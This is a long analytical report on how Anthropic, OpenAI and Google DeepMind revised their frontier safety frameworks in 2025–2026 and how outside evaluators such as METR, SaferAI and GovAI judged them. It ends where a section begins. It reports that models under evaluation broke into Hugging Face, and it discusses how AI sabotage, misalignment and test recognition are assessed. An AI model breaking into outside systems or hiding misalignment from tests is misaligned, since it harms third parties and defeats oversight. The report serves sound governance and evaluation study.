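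Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. It changed one footnote, about which thieves the security standard had to stop. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights, though it still covered employees without such access.

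The rule was about to become burdensome. If a model needed ASL-3 security and Anthropic couldn't provide it, the company first had to find an equally strong temporary measure, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If that failed, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

Anthropic reasoned that the danger at the biology threshold came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights. At the AI research threshold, the concern was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

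This argument is reasonable, but a small number of potential thieves makes theft only less likely, not less serious. A single insider who published the weights would give everyone an unprotected model permanently, whereas Anthropic can fix a jailbreak within days. The argument also didn't depend on anything new, so Anthropic could have made it seven months earlier, when it used version 2.0 to clarify which attackers the standard covered.

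The date could still be a coincidence. Anthropic had revised the policy three times in its first 20 months. If those revisions had come at random, the chance of at least one falling in the last month would have been 1 − (19/20)³, or about 14%, which is suspicious but far from proof. Karnofsky also reports that some employees had believed the security standard required something unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic most likely settled an unclear rule in the way that let it launch on schedule. It did have real protections against insiders, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, but it no longer had to show that they would work against the most dangerous insiders.

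### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic deleted its general promise to keep risks acceptable and the rules about pausing that went with it.

Version 3.0 also turned some specific requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security against state-level thieves for any model that dramatically accelerated AI research. Version 3.0 recommends that level of security for all developers, and Anthropic promises only to work on ambitious security projects and other Roadmap goals. Anthropic had expected to need a higher level of protection for models that could help make new kinds of biological weapons. It now promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses. GovAI points out that the policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation.

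In return, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rival models. It must also explain changes to its safeguards and any missed Roadmap goals. The old policy required reports on individual models but no regular public account of the company's overall risk.

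### How the clause on rivals changed

Every version of Anthropic's policy has made an exception in case competitors act recklessly, but that exception has grown into the policy's starting point. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". GovAI quotes Anthropic's example, in which a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

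Version 2.0 dropped the requirements that a rival be a bad actor and that catastrophe be close. It required only that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and that this posed a serious risk.

Version 3.0 reversed the default. Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and promises to do more in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
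|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it does |
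| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The difference is largest when nobody is sure what competitors are doing. Under version 2.0, the rules stayed in place in that situation because Anthropic needed a reason to relax them. The extra promises in version 3.0 don't apply without clear or strong evidence, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information it needs.

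The second situation will be especially rare, because it depends on all the leading competitors at once. Suppose there are four, and Anthropic thinks each has an 80% chance of being able to argue convincingly that its own models are safe. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four can is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, which is far from strong evidence.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his essay on the rewrite, Karnofsky says that the policy always included language about revising key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. This is true, but it understates the change. Readers of the first version would have expected Anthropic to keep its limits in nearly all circumstances, but they should now expect the strictest limits in version 3.0 to apply only in unusual ones.

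### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in under five months. The most important edits were to the threshold for automating AI research, because that threshold determines when the promises about rivals apply and when an outside reviewer must examine a heavily redacted Risk Report.

In version 3.0, a model crossed this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April 2, specified the pace of progress. This is harder to meet, since doubling researchers' productivity won't necessarily double the pace. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such gains into one year, for an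 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Version 3.4, effective July 8, addressed what to compare the pace of AI progress with. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and that the tools bring it back to the old rate. They have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because such a trend might continue unchanged and the company wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Under the current text, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. A model can also qualify if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

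Both edits narrowed the threshold as Anthropic's models approached it, which could suggest that the company was trying to avoid declaring a crossing. But on November 10, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic had also admitted in the July revision that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the two rewrites in three months support this.

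Version 3.3 made the threshold for new biological weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, whereas the old wording required only significant help. But under Anthropic's February text, the weapons had to threaten damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while under the May text a disaster comparable to COVID-19 is enough. A model could therefore cross the new threshold without having crossed the old one if it replaced a scarce expert in making a weapon about as deadly as that pandemic.

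Other edits changed who can see and question the reports. Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, which it was already doing, but also limits who sees the complete report. Anthropic used to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share it with at least 200 employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That makes sense for security, but Anthropic had also been relying on that wider group to object if the public version left out too much.

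Anthropic made a small change that loosened internal review and was easy to miss. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to criticise a draft Risk Report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to solicit comprehensive internal feedback and no longer specifies separate reviewers. The policy's changelog for version 3.1 mentions a change to internal feedback, but Anthropic's public notice of that version described only two clarifications and minor style edits.

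The Roadmap has changed in similar ways. Anthropic had promised to publish changes to Claude's constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). In July it reworded the promise so that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called the edit a clarification, but it can now train on a changed constitution for months before the 90-day period begins.

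Anthropic at least makes such comparisons possible. It publishes old versions of the policy, most with the edits marked, and its August 2026 Risk Report has a separate section on changes since the previous report. More changes may follow, since the company's October Roadmap includes a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

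### OpenAI's one revision and its unfinished second

OpenAI replaced its trial framework on April 15, 2025, after 16 months. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it made the change to focus more sharply on the most important risks, strengthen the requirements for safeguards and give clearer guidance on how to apply them.

An outside blog, AI Lab Watch, partly agreed. Its post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text "clearly better" but "totally inadequate", especially for models that act against their developers. The old framework had one sentence on that danger, while the new one covered it prominently, including when OpenAI uses models internally. But OpenAI didn't state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the post described the framework as not much of a commitment.

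OpenAI also removed persuasion in the revision, saying it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. The trial version had rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Mowshowitz objected to the removal in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He also put OpenAI's argument to the company's own o3 model, whose response called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". Because OpenAI wrote the definition, it was hardly an independent reason to stop tracking persuasion.

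A year later, OpenAI covered persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for meeting legal requirements that includes risk tiers for "harmful manipulation". The law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to restore a category it had dropped voluntarily.

The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release attracted the most attention in 2025. A news report published on the day of the revision, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), linked the change to growing competitive pressure. Three months later, OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High for biology, and the company's rules became demanding for the first time.

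OpenAI's clause is nevertheless tighter than the one in Anthropic's version 2.0. OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could act if a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also keep stronger safeguards than the rival and announce any change, so outsiders should be able to tell if it uses the clause.

The second revision is late. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities. On August 18, it announced changes, citing Astra and a separate incident in which models under evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by its April 2025 framework.

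One advantage of the delay is that OpenAI judged Astra by a definition it had written before the model existed, and didn't move the threshold. But the old rules were still in force when the company reached the level for which it had planned to improve them. OpenAI changed its safeguards before it changed the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that only wanted to relax its rules would be unlikely to accept that, so the revision looks like a genuine repair that OpenAI started after a failure.

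It is less clear who will carry out the revised rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Google DeepMind's revisions

Google DeepMind published the second version of its framework in February 2025, the third that September, and version 3.1 in April 2026. The second version described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic adopted a very similar condition a year later. Google DeepMind's condition drew far less criticism than Anthropic's version 3.0, probably because Google had never given the impression that it would stop unilaterally.

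In other respects, Google's framework has become more demanding. The third version added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, so the two companies reached opposite conclusions about much the same danger. Version 3.1 has a stricter security standard. These changes pass the test of direction, but the other tests are harder to apply because Google has said less about why it changed particular rules and hasn't published a self-review like Anthropic's.

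### The main changes compared

| Date | Change | Stated reason | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic doubles the interval between tests to six months | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests | A lesson from experience that also suited the company |
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces preset tests with a duty to show that a model is below the thresholds | The best tests change too often | An improvement, though harder for outsiders to check |
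| February 2025 | Google DeepMind links some protections to what the industry does | They do little good unless others adopt them | An open admission that it may not act alone |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests in advance | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels | A loosening before a deadline, partly offset by new thresholds |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | A narrower scope, which the law later widened |
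| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | A rival might lack comparable safeguards | Preparation for competitive pressure, with real conditions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk | A rule trimmed to fit a launch |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general pledge to pause and adds the Roadmap and Risk Reports | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe | Disputed |
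| April 2026 | Anthropic's Trust can request external reviews | None given | A real tightening |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redraws its threshold for new biological weapons | To track the threat better | Stricter about ability, looser about severity |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its AI research threshold | To detect runaway self-improvement | A repair to a vague threshold, which Anthropic then declared it had met |
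| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber abilities | A late repair after a failure |

### Two readings of version 3.0

On the favourable reading, Anthropic corrected a policy that had begun to distort its judgement. The most persuasive evidence is that it rejected an easy way to keep its pledge to pause. It hadn't yet defined the higher safety levels, so it could have written requirements that it could easily meet, which would have attracted much less attention than abandoning the pledge. Anthropic acknowledged this option but said that taking it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The company also acted before a model had reached those levels, kept its existing safeguards, and explained itself at length.

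Later events give this reading some support. Karnofsky had argued that a company will be more candid about crossing a threshold if the consequences are milder. Nine months after removing the harshest consequence, Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious threshold.

The rewrite can be read, unfavourably, as proof that a company loosens its limits when they start to constrain it. It clearly loosened the limits on the most dangerous future models, and it came only two weeks after Anthropic had struggled to show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the old threshold for AI research. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic was already writing sabotage reports whether or not a model had crossed that threshold.

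Only some of the stated reasons were new. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the strongest protections might be "outright impossible" without collective action, and cited RAND's finding that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". This difficulty was not a new discovery, because RAND had published its report on securing model weights in 2024 and Anthropic had listed it as guidance in version 2.2. In that version, the company still considered its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Anthropic did have newer evidence that its tests gave ambiguous results and that the federal government had lost interest in regulation.

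The replacements, Risk Reports and Roadmap goals, are valuable but serve a different purpose. They give outsiders more information about the danger and may lead staff to reduce it, but neither requires Anthropic to stop if the danger remains too high.

The two readings can both be true. A limit that a company is far from reaching has little effect on anyone's judgement, so if the old policy was distorting decisions, it had already begun to constrain the company. Anthropic can have been honest about the change and still have shown that a voluntary limit gives way under pressure. The favourable reading is mostly about the company's motives. The unfavourable one is about what outsiders can rely on, which matters more to someone deciding how much to trust the next such promise.

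Anthropic's promise to maintain ASL-3 protections is fairly credible, since it has already built them. Its promise to delay a model if Anthropic has a clear lead is more doubtful, because keeping that promise would mean giving up the lead, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has one.

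## What outside evaluators have found

Most outside assessments judge the published text of a framework, because few people outside a company have seen how its staff use it. A few reviewers, mainly at METR, have also read confidential risk assessments and other internal material, on terms the company accepted.

### Scores for the published texts

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave some more weight than others. The criteria include whether a company defines the most risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. For every score, the researchers quoted the passage it was based on, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so readers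 can challenge individual scores.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score only 54%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
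|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most in governance, where they can copy each other and much older industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies mentioned anything close. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

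Risk analysis looks harder, since a framework combining the best passages from all twelve texts would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero for having a way to find dangers that nobody has identified. Companies mostly addressed the risk of models escaping their developers' control by describing research they hoped to do. SaferAI acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

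The researchers concluded that frameworks may be better at helping a company improve than at holding it to account. They found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, and often couldn't tell who had the final say. This partly supports judging frameworks by the deliberation they force. If the texts are too vague for outsiders to enforce, any value they have must lie mostly inside the company, but it doesn't follow that they have much value there.

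The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. For the summer edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sent each one a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, which the institute averaged on the American scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

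| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

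The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. It recommended that Anthropic reverse that change and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It also criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for leaving unclear which body, if any, could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

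Both assessments put Anthropic first, but their agreement counts for less because they aren't fully independent. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the frameworks section, although its own experts did the grading. The index also includes some matters of opinion. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who disagrees with that statement won't regard endorsing it as a safety practice.

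### What a text score leaves out

A company could score three times the SaferAI median by copying the best paragraphs from its rivals' frameworks, without changing how it works. Two companies with identical frameworks would get the same score even if one delayed a launch because of its safety assessment and the other wrote its assessment to fit the launch date.

The index's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but found that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They could see this only because the dispute had become public.

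Evaluators can also underrate a company that thinks carefully about its risks but publishes little, perhaps because its lawyers prefer that. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, has to assume that official reports are true, and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. SaferAI notes as limitations of its study that companies may not do what they have written, and that it scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

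These scores are still useful because they measure whether a company has promised anything specific enough to break. Anyone judging frameworks as promises needs to know that first.

### GovAI's change of mind

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed Anthropic's version 3.0 for GovAI. They weighed the reasons for the rewrite and did not give a score. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they came to a more positive view.

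Williams and Freund worried mainly that without the pledge to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Pausing would have shown the world that a leading company thought the danger was serious, and breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal. They didn't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admits to high risk and then justifies a release. They also feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to drop their own pledges without publishing anything in return.

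Comparing Anthropic's options changed their minds. The company could have kept the pledge and paused, but it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier and its ability to do safety research there. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. The evaluators preferred the third option, which was to drop the pledge, explain why, and disclose more. They had never thought a pause was likely, so they didn't think much had been lost.

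They also valued the Risk Reports for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally and for explaining its decisions to go ahead. At the time, no other frontier company explained such decisions in a structured way.

The comparison is persuasive about honesty, but it leaves out some options that Williams and Freund raise themselves. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have been very burdensome. They also point out that if the obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

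Williams and Freund's strongest complaint was that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and its policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic had said that no established organisations could do such reviews more widely. Williams and Freund answered that a commitment to work with reviewers would encourage such organisations to form. Seven months after their criticism, Anthropic gave METR a desk in its offices.

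### Reviews of the reasoning

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR reviewed the February 11 version and a revised version it received on March 3, and listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix. It expected the public version to change to reflect Anthropic's revisions.

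These reviews can test whether a company's argument supports its conclusion, which a text score can't do. For example, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the risk that models act on goals their developers never intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 20. They describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they read only Anthropic's internal version of the report.

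Anthropic built that section around eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects everything it does and that the company doesn't know about. Four arguments support this claim, drawing on earlier Claude models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the current models' behaviour. Anthropic says each argument shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how well the four combine.

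Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with a 50% estimate that a model is misaligned, and that each argument for its safety is three times as likely to hold up if the model is aligned than if it is not. Four independent arguments would raise the odds of alignment to 81 to 1, leaving about a 1% chance of misalignment. But if all four assume that testing would have revealed misalignment, together they may be little stronger than one argument. The odds would then be about 3 to 1, and the chance of misalignment about 25%. Anthropic lists, as one of the section's limitations, that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

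Reviewers who have only the report can check this kind of reasoning, but not whether staff ran the tests as described or left out an awkward incident. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so isn't an independent reviewer.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to reassure people.

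### Access, vetoes and redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October 20 review and to redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing, and that during its check they changed some wording and other minor points but none of their conclusions. Their statement is reassuring about this review but not about reviews in general, because readers would never learn of one that a company had blocked.

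METR and Anthropic had already agreed on different terms for later work. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace at Anthropic and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

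| | Misalignment review, October 20 | Embedded evaluators, announced October 15 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR can see | The internal Risk Report | Internal tools and information, much as an employee can |
| Can Anthropic block publication? | Yes | No |
| Can Anthropic redact? | Yes, any part | Yes, some sensitive information |

Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. It can't publish everything because some details would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and share reasoned conclusions. It is working with SecureBio and Accenture.

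METR published its own approach a day before Anthropic's announcement. That approach lets METR tell readers whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether training may be hiding worse misalignment, whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR takes no payment for this work, but it accepts access and free use of models, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw both.

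Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more, because evaluators who see more confidential information have more that they can't publish. The lightweight review was published without redactions, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public then has to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

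Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why an outside review may not be enough. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants have settled methods and companies make standard claims, but research on losing control of AI has neither. Experts can disagree about the same evidence, so Cotra wants others to be able to examine and dispute the evidence itself. Readers of a redacted review learn what METR thinks, but other researchers get little they can test.

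Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies anyway. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is sound. The point also applies to deliberation, because a reviewer who arrives at the end sees the finished case and none of the alternatives that staff considered.

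Other companies have also given METR access, though less of it. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases marked in the report.

### OpenAI's evaluators and its dismissed researchers

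On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Two months later, OpenAI signed pilot agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. The pilot appears much more restrictive than the pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the work they would do, but agreed that the terms fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

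Between the pledge and the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni ("OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", Associated Press, October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

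The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the job was to talk to METR, but the company objected to how Korbak did it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed. Both could be partly true, since a company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about who may share what, and an employee can break such a rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR five weeks after the dismissals, so it evidently hadn't decided to shut METR out.

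Other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an evaluator. Unless they also know exactly what the three did wrong, their safest course is to say less. This effect doesn't depend much on who is right in the dispute.

When employees are afraid to object, their silence is harder to interpret. Suppose ten employees privately think a release is unsafe, and each has a 30% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that at least one speaks up is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so leadership can take some reassurance from silence. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the figure falls to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even executives who wanted to hear objections would then learn very little from a review meeting without any. The numbers are invented, but a framework that relies on staff to raise concerns loses much of its value in this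 way without any change to its text.

A company could limit the damage by writing down what employees may tell an evaluator, and by letting evaluators approach staff without a manager present. It could also ask an outside party to review any dismissal that involved contact with an evaluator.

### What an outsider would need to see

Drafts are the easiest evidence to provide. If an early draft of a risk assessment rates a danger as moderate and the final version rates it as low, a reviewer can ask what new evidence emerged between the two. METR's paired reviews already do something somewhat similar, but they compare a report before and after outside criticism. Drafts written before METR saw any version would reveal more about the company's internal deliberation.

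A record of dissent should include each objection, its date, and the answer. It doesn't need names, and omitting them would protect people. The most informative entries would be objections that leadership overruled and that turned out to be right. A company that can produce some of these probably keeps an honest record. If the record contains only objections the company accepted, then the company has either been very lucky or edited the record.

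Reversed decisions matter most, and a company could report them without revealing secrets. It could publish how many releases its safety staff reviewed in a year and how many it delayed, narrowed or cancelled as a result. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview would count only if the assessment came first and changed an existing plan. Only dated plans can show whether the company had always intended a limited release, so someone with internal access needs to check the counts.

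Predictions recorded before the results are known are hard to fake. Experts made such forecasts for the laboratory trial of novices, and the results showed how wrong most of the experts were. A company's assessors could likewise write down, before each important test, the result they expect and what they would recommend if it came out badly. If they wrote in March that a score above 70% should delay the launch, and the model scored 78% in April but launched anyway, they would have to explain why, in public or at least to an evaluator. Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6 came after the test scores, so it couldn't provide such predictions.

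Forecasts can also be scored. A common method is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and average the results, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to ten events, nine of which happen, scores 0.09, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Ten forecasts are too few to rank two companies, but a few years of forecasts would show whether a safety team understands its models or is regularly surprised by them.

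An embedded evaluator such as METR could check all of this by holding the sealed forecasts, comparing the drafts, and publishing only how often the staff were right and how often their advice changed a release.

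## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research in autumn 2026

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Within five weeks of the team finishing, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and then delayed training its next model. People who judge frameworks by their predictions will ask whether the threshold gave warning in time, while those who judge them by deliberation will ask whether the measuring and reviewing contributed to the delay.

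### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two routes to the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's researchers. The second, which was the one that mattered in the autumn, is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

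The words "expect" and "plausible" let Anthropic declare the threshold crossed before anyone can prove it. Comparing against the fastest rate makes this harder to do, because a company can't choose an unusually slow period as its baseline and claim to have doubled its pace.

### From "not yet" to a determination

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered the models the company was using on July 15. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), these included Mythos 5 and an internal model, Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful and which Anthropic didn't plan to release. In the public version of the report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but not yet a factor of 2, and it kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* found noticeably less conviction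 behind that rating than before, since the models had outgrown the company's best tests.

Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and thought that calling this about 2 would have been more informative than calling it below 2.

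METR was right about this. Anthropic gave the public its best guess but didn't say how close the call was, although admitting that the factor might exceed 2 would hardly have helped a competitor. The omission also counts against Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid about a threshold once crossing it no longer means a pause, because Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier.

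The public wording changed quickly once Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in its IPO documents. Zinner compared the successive versions.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had already once failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards |
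| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had "made a determination that we have met this threshold" |

The last two statements are compatible. Anthropic said it based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic declared in a paragraph of a share prospectus that its most important threshold had been met. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

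### How METR measured the pace

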